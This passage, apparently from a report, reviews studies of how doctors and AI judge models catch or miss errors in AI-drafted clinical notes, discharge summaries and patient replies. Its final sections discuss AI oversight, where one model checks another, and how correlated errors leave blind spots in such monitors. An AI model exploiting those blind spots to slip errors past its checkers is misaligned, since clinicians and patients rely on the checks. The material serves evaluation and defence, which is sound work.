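*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department. It was posted in October 2026 on medRxiv, a site for medical papers that have not yet passed peer review. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, staff reviewed drafts by a language model that ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

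Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They were much better at removing one kind of error than the other:

| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Removed or corrected | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

For a reviewer with the chart open, the abbreviations should be the easier task, because she can compare each expansion with the original letters instead of searching the whole chart. The doctors may have relied more on memory. A doctor who has just treated a child knows whether she ordered an X-ray, so she can delete a false mention of one without looking anything up. But if she wrote "BS normal", meaning breath sounds, and the draft has "bowel sounds normal", she may not notice the error, because she may well have listened to both. This explanation is a guess, because the figures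 cover what the doctors corrected but not how they read the drafts.

The numbers are also small. A model that expands an abbreviation wrongly once may do so every time, so a few abbreviations could account for most of the 22.

No discrepancy left in the final physician-facing records, in either group, was rated seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-drafted records, the trial could easily have missed a rare serious error. If 5% of such records had a serious error, a sample of 58 would contain none about one time in 20. Families in the two groups understood the discharge information about equally well. The trial took place in a single department and did not follow the children's health afterwards.

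### Serious errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues, whose study of two AI scribes appeared earlier, also tested whether doctors notice dangerous errors in AI-drafted replies on a patient portal, a website where patients message their clinic. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the 2025 study. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

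One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Each error was missed by 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the four flawed drafts, and only one doctor corrected them all. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that five of the 20 flagged the missing warning about ketoacidosis.

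That is a detection rate of 25% for a serious omission. The rates for the other three errors were between 25% and 35%, so the doctors did about as badly with errors they could see on the screen. The study had only 20 doctors and one example of each error, so it can't establish whether omissions are harder to catch. But it weakens the idea that people miss omissions mainly because they have to rely on memory, since the child's symptoms were in the message the doctors were answering.

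In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Reviewers' confidence in a tool is therefore poor evidence that they are catching its errors.

All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. The patients were also fictitious, and doctors may read more carefully when a real child could come to harm, or less carefully at the end of a long clinic.

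### Whether editing improves a draft

A reviewer can also make a draft worse by deleting correct information. Two hospital studies compared documents before and after editing, with conflicting results.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), Song, Park and colleagues asked six emergency doctors in South Korea to write discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, the doctors edited AI drafts for the same cases, presented in a new order. Three other doctors then scored the manually typed notes, the AI drafts and the edited drafts without knowing which were which.

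*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen doctors completed the trial. Each wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients, with or without AI drafts, and specialists scored the results.

| What the graders scored | Written without AI | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
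|---|---|---|---|
| Korean notes, completeness (out of 5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Korean notes, correctness (out of 5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Korean notes, conciseness (out of 5) | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Kyoto summaries, overall quality (out of 10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Kyoto referral letters, overall quality (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

In the Korean study, editing made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and less correct, probably because the doctors cut some useful text. The losses were only about a tenth of a point and may not be real. The graders saw each draft six times, once alongside each doctor's notes, so they could have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first time each grader saw a case, the differences in completeness and correctness were no longer statistically significant. However, that analysis used only a sixth of the ratings,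 so it was also less likely to detect a small difference. The graders also did not agree closely on correctness.

The Kyoto doctors clearly improved their drafts, but they had more to improve because the drafts scored below what doctors wrote unaided. The Korean drafts, which came from a model the team had trained on 592 of the hospital's own cases, scored above the doctors' notes before anyone edited them. Review may improve weak drafts much more than strong ones. The Kyoto results are limited, though, because only one specialist graded each case and the eye department had helped develop the tool.

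Overall scores like these mix errors with style and organisation. Song and colleagues also looked for specific errors in their 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invention, a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six doctors removed the invention, but the least experienced left it in.

For the omissions, the team checked whether the doctors had included the missing items in the notes they wrote without AI. In 21 of 36 notes, they had not. Song and colleagues conclude that the items probably didn't matter much. Doctors may also tend to overlook these items, which would make them less likely to notice when a draft leaves them out. The team did not count how often the doctors put the missing items back, so the audit gives no detection rate for omissions.

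### Why the number of edits is a poor measure

Software can log every change a reviewer makes, so edits are easy to count. Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, says it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments after it releases a model, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers who study drafted replies to patients often use edit distance, a measure of how much the text changed. These figures can show how much work a draft creates, but they don't reliably show how many errors the reviewer caught.

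Many edits have nothing to do with errors, so a reviewer can have a high edit count and still miss a wrong dose. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, one clinician described drafts as "too wordy and paragraphy", and many said they edited notes to make them sound professional or fit the hospital's format. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected names, doses and other details, but also turned paragraphs into bullet lists and moved text between sections.

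In Biro and colleagues' study, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each flawed draft, but only 7 to 9 sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited it and still left the error in. The pattern was the same on a larger scale in the paediatric trial, where doctors edited 83% of the drafts but left in 20 of the 44 additions and wrong expansions.

A low edit count is just as hard to interpret, because the draft may have been good or the reviewer may have barely read it. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, tried AI-drafted summaries on 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the text in AI drafts than in physician-written summaries, but senior doctors later found more inaccuracies in the notes that began as AI drafts, according to Becker’s Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

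To measure the review itself, somebody has to compare the draft and the final record with the source and note whether each error in the draft is gone from the final version. They should also count correct statements that the reviewer deleted or changed, since the Korean results suggest these losses may matter. This takes much more work than logging edits, so an organisation would probably do it on a sample.

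### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

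The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops probably overstate how much bad suggestions hurt accuracy compared with no suggestion, because good suggestions may have helped the radiologists. Still, bad suggestions often seem to have stopped even experts from seeing what was in the image.

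The experiment involved ratings on a fixed scale, not text. The review describes it as plausible that fluent, confident writing makes the bias stronger, but found no study that tested this directly. William Small, who led the NYU study, told Becker's Hospital Review that people are especially prone to the bias when they are multitasking, because copying and pasting is easy.

People also miss errors because they pay less attention when errors are rare. In Asgari and colleagues' notes, discussed earlier, doctors found one hallucination for every 68 sentences. Someone who reads dozens of correct sentences in a row will find it hard to read the next one with suspicion. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in their study, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error. They did not vary the number of flawed drafts, so they could not test this explanation.

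If attention does fall as errors become rarer, a better model may not produce better records. The number of errors that survive review is

$$\text{errors left} = \text{errors in the drafts} \times (1 - \text{detection rate})$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 drafts contain 20 errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, leaving 8 in the final records. A new model halves the errors to 10, but the reviewers, who now seldom find any, relax and catch only 20%, which again leaves 8. An organisation that measured only the quality of its drafts would see a large improvement and have no reason to check the final records.

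Reviewers also need time and access to the source. The Korean doctors took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a note themselves and 32 seconds to finish one from a draft. If a doctor spent another 40 seconds comparing the draft with the chart, the saving would be gone. The saving may also be smaller in practice, because the doctors had already worked on each case an hour before.

Other studies found mixed effects on time:

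| Setting | Effect of AI drafts on time |
|---|---|
| Kyoto discharge summaries | 59 seconds faster, not statistically significant |
| Kyoto referral letters | 53 seconds slower, not statistically significant |
| Stanford discharge summaries | 2.9 minutes faster, not statistically significant |
| NYU replies to patients | About 20 seconds faster |

The Stanford figure is from the ten-week pilot of daily drafts mentioned earlier, as reported in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Nearly a third of the doctors there believed they were saving more than 15 minutes per summary. A manager who planned staffing around that belief would leave too little time for review. For the NYU replies, TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* warns that reviewing and editing drafts could offset the gain. A Dartmouth-led analysis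 of more than 146,000 patient conversations also found that drafts sometimes add editing work, according to C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*.

The problem grows with volume, because a model can produce drafts much faster than people can check them. Suppose a council has a model copy 1,000 old planning decisions into a table overnight, and an officer needs three minutes to compare each row with its scan. Checking them all would take her 50 hours, and the model could produce another 1,000 the next night. If she has only ten hours, she gets 36 seconds per decision. She can mark every row as reviewed, but she won't be able to read most of the scans. Checking 200 rows properly would take the same ten hours, and would at least let the council estimate how many errors the table contains.

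### Links to the source

Several tools now link each statement in a draft to the passage it came from. NYU Langone added such links after its study so doctors can check a fact without searching through the notes. In the paediatric trial, a link might have shown "BS normal" next to "bowel sounds normal" and prompted the doctor to pause.

It is still unclear how much links help doctors catch errors. NYU Langone planned a randomised trial of its tool, but the trial would compare doctors who have the tool with doctors who don't, so it couldn't separate the effect of the links from the effect of the drafts. The Stanford drafts also included citations, and doctors there still reported the errors described earlier. Because every draft had citations, we can't tell whether the doctors would have noticed fewer errors without them.

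Links help only if reviewers open them, which takes time. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged about 29 sentences. At five seconds per link, checking one link per sentence would take nearly two and a half minutes. If the summaries at Stanford were of similar length, that would use up most of the time saved there. A hurried reviewer may also assume that a statement is correct because it has a link.

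Links do little to help reviewers find omissions, because a missing statement has no link. The software would instead have to highlight the parts of the source that the draft does not use. The reviewer would then have to judge which of those parts matter, and a long chart would have a great many.

### Reviewing the riskiest parts first

A reviewer with little time could focus on the parts of a draft that are most often wrong. In the paediatric trial, a program could have listed each expansion the model made next to the original abbreviation. If the doctors had then corrected every wrong expansion, the number of surviving errors would have fallen from 20 to 4 at best. They would also have had to read through many correct expansions.

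The list of errors doctors should check for depends on the tool and the type of document. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* recommends extra attention to patients' social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms they report, because the scribes in that study most often left these out. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers found 11 invented details about follow-up appointments and 7 invented instructions on when to return to hospital. They also found 15 cases where the model had filled in text redacted for privacy. Real charts don't have these redactions, so a hospital that copied its list from the study would have doctors looking for an error they are unlikely to see.

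Even a good list leaves a lot unchecked. Allergies and medicines were the largest group of errors in Fox and colleagues' audit, but a perfect check of those fields would have missed more than 80% of the findings. Checking them might still be worthwhile, because errors in medicines can cause serious harm. But reviewers might read everything outside the list less carefully than before, and neither of the studies that suggest where to look tested this.

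### Answering before seeing the draft

The reviewer can also record her own answer before seeing the draft. A radiologist who has already rated a mammogram can't simply adopt the machine's rating, and if the two ratings differ, she has a reason to look again. Double extraction, discussed earlier, works on the same principle.

The Korean study happened to follow this order. Each doctor wrote a full note before editing the draft of the same case, and five of six then removed the invented splint. No group saw the drafts first, so it isn't clear whether writing the note helped.

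In the study, writing a note and then editing the AI's draft took about 102 seconds, compared with about 70 seconds for writing the note alone. A hospital that did this for every note would spend nearly 50% more time on notes than it did without the AI. The edited notes scored only 0.2 points higher than the doctors' own notes on completeness and correctness, which may not justify the extra time.

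In a quicker version, the doctor would answer a few important questions instead of writing a whole note. Before seeing a drafted reply, for example, she might have to choose whether the patient needs care today, this week or not at all. With the child who had ketoacidosis, she would have to think about the symptoms before reading the advice about stomach viruses. If she chose "today" and the draft didn't mention urgent care, a program could flag the mismatch. This would take a few seconds per message. It would not have helped with the misspelt medicine or the outdated vaccine advice, and a doctor who answers the same question a hundred times a day may start to click "not at all" out of habit.

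## What AI judges detect and what they miss

A doctor who compares every AI-drafted note with the chart can lose most of the time the draft saved. A second language model can check the note against the transcript for less than a cent, so an organisation could afford to check every record this way. These AI judges are fairly good at detecting statements that the source contradicts or does not support, but much worse at detecting omissions. Most of the evidence comes from medical notes.

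### How a judge decides what to flag

Software gives the judge the source, the record and an instruction, such as "check that the transcript supports every statement in this note". The judge may answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10. If it gives a score, somebody has to choose a threshold, such as flagging every note that scores 7 or less.

Suppose a judge gives most sound notes a 9 and most bad notes a 6. Flagging every note that scores 7 or less then catches most of the bad notes and few of the sound ones. But if the judge gives most notes of both kinds an 8, no threshold separates them. A threshold of 7 flags almost none of the notes, and a threshold of 8 flags nearly all of them.

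A stricter instruction can have the same effect as a higher threshold, making a judge flag more texts without making it any better at telling bad texts from good ones. Fox and colleagues ran two versions of a judge on 300 clinical texts that physicians had labelled, 156 with one error each and 144 with none. One version checked only for accuracy, and the other also checked for completeness. The added instruction raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. When compared at the same false alarm rate of 10%, both versions caught about 51% of the errors.

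The number of flags is therefore a poor guide to a judge's quality. The same team's strict and lenient reviews, discussed earlier, flagged 28% and 97% of the same notes.

### Five hundred pairs of notes

In an August 2026 companion paper to their audit of AI scribes, Fox and colleagues tested how well AI judges detect omissions. They work for Composo, an evaluation company that stands to gain if customers believe that ordinary judges miss omissions. The team recommends two solutions, and the one it explains better is its own design. The lead author, a physician, designed the study, ran the experiments and did the clinical checks of the judges' work. But the team also tested the judge that Composo uses in production, which did badly, and published the note pairs, prompts and judgements.

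The test needed notes known to lack a particular fact. A model listed the facts in each consultation transcript, three more model calls checked the list, and the team repaired a note to match it. The team used the repaired notes as the standard because notes written by clinicians also contain errors. It then made a flawed copy of each repaired note by changing one thing. The flawed copy lacks a fact in 298 of the 500 pairs and has something added or altered in the other 202. The main results use 495 pairs, leaving out five whose consultations the team had used to develop a prompt.

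Removing a fact completely was difficult. Of the 1,791 facts the team located in the clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. A panel of models accepted only 71 of the team's 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. It rejected most of the others because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The team therefore also built notes that still contained part of the fact or a full restatement of it.

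The main measure is a paired score. The judge rates both versions of a note separately, and the score is the share of pairs in which it rates the flawed version lower, with ties counting as half. One judge rated the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both versions the same rating in 63%, so its score was

$$0.27 + \frac{0.63}{2} = 0.585$$

A judge that guesses scores 0.5. A clinic has only one version of each note, so the team also measured how often each judge flagged a note shown on its own, both with and without an omission.

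### Eight judges with the same weakness

The team built eight judges by combining three choices. The judge checked accuracy alone or accuracy and completeness, it gave a yes or no or a score, and it answered once or eight times, with the team averaging the answers. All eight used the same GPT model with no extended reasoning. These are the four that answered eight times:

| What the judge checked, and its answer | Paired score, additions and alterations | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
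|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes or no | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy, score | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The four judges that answered once scored 0.79 to 0.91 on additions and alterations and 0.50 to 0.59 on omissions. All eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

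None of the eight judges was usable on single notes. The judge with the highest detection rate, 42.3%, also flagged almost a third of the notes that had no omission. The other seven flagged notes with an omission only slightly more often than notes without one.

Composo's production judge had the same weakness, scoring 0.886 on additions and alterations and 0.518 on omissions. Two of the eight designs also had it when the team ran them on a Gemini model. They scored above 0.95 on additions and alterations but only 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of the Gemini judges caught 19% to 21% of single notes with an omission, at a false alarm rate below 4%. A simple judge can therefore be somewhat useful with the right model, although the team could not turn off the Gemini model's reasoning setting.

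The study has no outside labels for its omissions, so no independent reviewer has confirmed that a clinician would call each missing fact a fault. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study by DeLucia and colleagues (2026), in which judges performed at or slightly above chance when assessing the completeness of medical chatbots' answers.

The doctors discussed earlier, who reviewed drafted replies to patients, did about equally badly on omissions and on other errors. The gap between the two kinds of error may therefore be specific to models, but the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

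### Why a gap is hard to find

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a task that needs no judgement about importance. They gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines, which an ordinary file comparison program would identify without error. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software.

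The F1 score used to grade the models combines recall and precision, and reaches 100% only if a model lists every missing line and nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96.0% on numbers but only 40.0% on software changes, though no model did better on software changes. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is worrying for anyone looking for a single dropped fact.

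Three models found nearly all of the Harry Potter lines that the team inserted, scoring about 99.5% on poems. The same models scored between 30% and 74% at finding lines the team had deleted from poems.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism most current language models use to select which parts of their input to draw on. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to attend to. To test this, they put the marker "missing line" at each gap. Claude's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and the two other models they tested improved by about 17 and 22 points.

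The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help whatever the cause. Even with the markers, Claude scored only 65% on software changes. The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better on such a simple task. A high score would still not show that a model can find omissions in clinical notes, where it has to recognise that a fact is missing even though the note words everything differently from the transcript.

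### Rewording, voting and automatic optimisation

If an omission leaves the judge nothing to examine, telling it to look harder should not help much. Fox and colleagues tried several such instructions.

Composo's production judge had the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered the detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1% in all three versions, so the replacement was a real improvement, and the only one that came from rewording. The judge still flagged about one complete note in eight, which is above the 10% maximum that the team considered usable.

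Asking the judge eight times and averaging the answers raised the paired score on omissions by a mean of only 0.036. Averaging reduces random variation between answers, but it can't recover a fact that the judge misses every time.

The team also used GEPA, software that tries a prompt on examples, has a model rewrite it to address the mistakes, and keeps the rewrites that score better. One rewrite scored 5.2 points higher than the original prompt on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. An optimised judge should therefore be tested on records that were not used to select it.

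The search was handicapped because the team ran every candidate prompt without extended reasoning. GEPA's winning prompt in an early run had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each, which takes a lot of reasoning. With reasoning turned on, the same prompt's score on omissions in new consultations rose from 0.546 to 0.669. Reasoning also raised an ordinary judge's omission score from 0.570 to 0.670, but it improved that judge's scores on additions and alterations too, and the gap between those scores and the omission score widened.

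### Checking one fact at a time

A judge has something specific to look for when it is asked "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" rather than "Is anything missing?" Two of the methods that Fox and colleagues tested replace the open question with a list of specific ones.

In their pipeline, a model first lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without access to the note. Another model call removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest. The judge then looks for each remaining fact in the note, and a program flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

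The single-prompt method uses GEPA's prompt with reasoning turned on. In one call, the judge lists the facts, checks them and returns a score. The software flags anything that scores below 10.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
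| Paired score, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired score, additions and alterations | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 for one call |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its importance and a quotation | A score |

The single prompt's detection and false alarm rates come from a majority vote over three runs, so reproducing them would take three calls.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes and 150 of them have an omission. At these rates, the pipeline would flag 37 of the 150 and 23 of the other 850, so about 62% of its flags would be right. The single prompt would flag 55 of the 150 and 53 of the 850, so about 51% of its flags would be right. Both would miss most of the omissions. The pipeline's flags would also take less time to follow up, because each one names a fact to look for, whereas a reviewer given only a score of 9 has to go back to the whole transcript.

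Most of the improvement seems to come from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, the judge's paired score rose only from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a verdict on each fact, reached 0.786 on the same notes.

How the program combines those verdicts also matters. One missing fact among 38 lowers the share of facts covered by less than three percentage points, and that share varies by about as much among complete notes. In a test on 47 consultations, flagging notes whose share fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of those with an omission. Flagging any note that missed a critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same 2.1% false alarm rate.

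That rule depends on the importance grades, which are open to dispute. The lead author regraded ten facts that the pipeline had graded critical. He agreed that one was critical at first, and that six were after he considered more context, though he thought all ten mattered clinically. Dropping the grades would be worse. A cruder fact-by-fact judge listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them, which meant it flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

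The pipeline checks whether the note contains the listed facts, so an invented statement that leaves those facts intact will not lower the note's score. A clinic that used the pipeline would need another judge to look for additions.

The team built the test with a method much like the pipeline's, listing facts from the transcript with some of the same models, and this similarity might explain why the pipeline did well. The cruder judge's results are useful evidence against this explanation. It used different prompts and took its facts from a different model, but its underlying score on omissions was about as high as the pipeline's. The lead author also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. This review adds little evidence because it covered only ten notes and the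 reviewer had designed the pipeline.

### Results on real notes

The test notes were simpler than real ones because each had a single known fault. Fox and colleagues therefore ran both methods on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes. The audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of these and no error in the other 174.

| | Notes with an omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
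| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods caught more omissions, but their false alarms rose to seven or eight times the earlier rates. Some of these flags may have been correct, because the audit's strict panel rejected many possible omissions. Still, a clinic that expected to review 6% of its sound notes would have had to review 44%.

After the team used the real notes to choose a new threshold for the single prompt, the prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of the others. The team did not do this for the pipeline, so it is unknown whether the pipeline can reach a tolerable false alarm rate on real notes. Of the 45 flags the pipeline raised on notes with a confirmed omission, 34 named the same fact as the audit.

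A hospital therefore has to set its threshold using its own notes, including some that people have checked and found complete. It can't take one from a published study or a vendor's demonstration.

### A fact that survives elsewhere in the note

In one test note, the examination section no longer records an abnormal finding, so the examination reads as normal. The doctor's assessment further down still refers to the finding, but both methods pass the note.

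The test set has 57 notes like this, in which the missing fact is still stated elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of them. The single prompt flagged four, or 7.0%, which is about how often it flags complete notes. Without these 57 notes, detection would be 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt.

The note still contains the fact, so the judges are arguably right. The loss is small for someone who reads the whole note, and the surviving mention was often in the assessment and plan, where a doctor is likely to look. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs that the team built, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the removed one, so someone who reads only one section could miss the fact.

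A judge that searches the whole note for each fact will find the restatement and mark the fact as present. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, so that a finding counts only if it appears in the section where it belongs. They have not tested this, and it might produce many new false alarms because doctors differ in where they put things.

### Where judges agree with clinicians

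The most favourable results are for statements already in the record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker from Stanford that splits a hospital summary into short statements. For each one, it retrieves up to 50 related facts from the patient's record, and a judge decides whether they support the statement, fail to support it or don't address it.

The team compared the checker's verdicts with those of 25 clinicians, three of whom labelled each statement. The majority label was the reference answer, and other clinicians settled the cases where all three disagreed. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that in the published version the checker agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements. The highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%.

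This does not show that the checker is better than a clinician, because a majority label is more reliable than one person's. Suppose there are only two labels, and each clinician independently gives the right one with probability $p$. Two clinicians then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two clinicians are each right 94% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree about 89% of the time. Clinicians who agree on 88.5% of statements could therefore each be right about 94% of the time, which is roughly how well the checker did. Matching a clinician would still be a good result for a program that can check every summary.

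The 93.2% also doesn't measure how many unsupported statements were detected, and most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported. Even people found the unsupported statements harder to judge. In the preprint, agreement among clinicians fell to between 31% and 34% on statements in AI-written summaries that at least one of them had marked as unsupported. Selecting disputed statements is bound to lower the figure, but the drop still suggests that the reference answers are least certain for the statements a checker most needs to catch.

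Chung and colleagues say that the checker does not address omissions, so their results are compatible with those of Fox and colleagues, whose judges also did well on content that was present.

Judges can also rate a whole summary. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes one by Croxford and colleagues that scored summaries on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. Its scores agreed closely with clinicians' (0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and it took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about 10 minutes. But a thoroughness score doesn't show which omissions, if any, the judge noticed. Judges can also do worse in other fields. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, mentioned earlier, the GPT 5.4 judge's scores explained at most 25% of the variation in the purpose-built programs' scores.

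Stanford's checker also depends on a complete record. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes its data, which come from one Boston hospital and consist mostly of intensive care notes and the reports of heart tests and scans. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had also read notes from other wards and spoken to the patients. On their summaries, the preprint version agreed with the clinicians only about 79% of the time, even when the team counted "not supported" and "not addressed" as the same answer. If a doctor corrects an AI draft with something the patient told her that morning, the checker may flag the correction because the record doesn't mention it yet.

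## When the checking model shares the errors of the model it checks

An AI judge may come from the same company as the model that wrote the record, or may have been trained on much of the same text. If the two tend to make errors on the same items, the judge will miss many of the other model's errors, and a second judge may miss most of the same ones.

### The case for AI oversight

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use "AI oversight" to mean having language models evaluate and supervise other models. The practical argument for it is that people can't check records as fast as models produce them. The model discussed earlier copies 1,000 planning decisions overnight, and a judge model that costs a cent per record can check them all for $10.

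Checking is also often easier than producing. Solving a sudoku can take half an hour, while checking a finished one takes a minute. Similarly, a model may need to search 200 documents to find the end date of a shop's lease, but a checker given the date and the page number has to read only one page.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using nine sets of problems and 37 open models, which anyone can download. They measured how much more often a model's answers were right when a checker had accepted them than they were overall. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gains were consistently larger on maths and logic problems. None of the problems involved comparing a record with its source.

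The advantage disappears when the checker has to repeat the step that caused the error. If a "3" on a scan looks like an "8", the second model has to read the same smudged digit as the first. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about medical images. A proposed answer gives the checker something to test, but the checker may still have to find the same faint feature in the image.

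### The chance that two checkers both miss an error

Suppose two checkers each miss a share $p$ of the real errors. If their misses are independent, the share missed by both is $p^2$. The correlation between their misses, $\varphi$ (phi), is 0 in that case and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors.

To derive the general formula, give each checker a 1 for an error it misses and a 0 for one it catches. The product of the two numbers is 1 only when both miss, so the average product is the chance of a joint miss. An average product equals the product of the averages, $p^2$, plus the covariance. Each checker's number has variance $p(1-p)$, and $\varphi$ is the covariance divided by that variance, so

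$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p)$$

Take 10,000 records, 500 of which contain an error, and two checkers that each miss 20% of errors. One checker alone would leave 100.

| Correlation between misses | Share of errors both miss | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60 |
| 1 | 20% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker removes 40 errors, half as many as an independent checker would. On average, this is the same as if the second checker worked independently on half of the errors and copied the first checker's verdict on the rest.

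Correlation increases the number of missed errors by a larger factor when each checker misses fewer errors. If each misses 5%, independent checkers would leave about 1.3 of the 500 errors, while checkers with a correlation of 0.5 would leave about 13. That is about ten times as many, compared with three times in the table.

If the checkers have different miss rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the formula becomes

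$$p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The same reasoning applies to a writer and its checker. Suppose each misreads 5% of fields, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. On the fields that the writer gets wrong, the checker is also wrong about 53% of the time. If the checker reads the same wrong value, it will confirm the error.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, which covered 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, which covered 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13%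 for random picking.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even after adjusting for shared company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. That is the quantity $q$ in the earlier formula for double extraction, not $\varphi$. In a table of surnames, $q$ might be lower than 60% because a name can be wrong in many ways. It might be higher for faint digits, which have only a few plausible misreadings.

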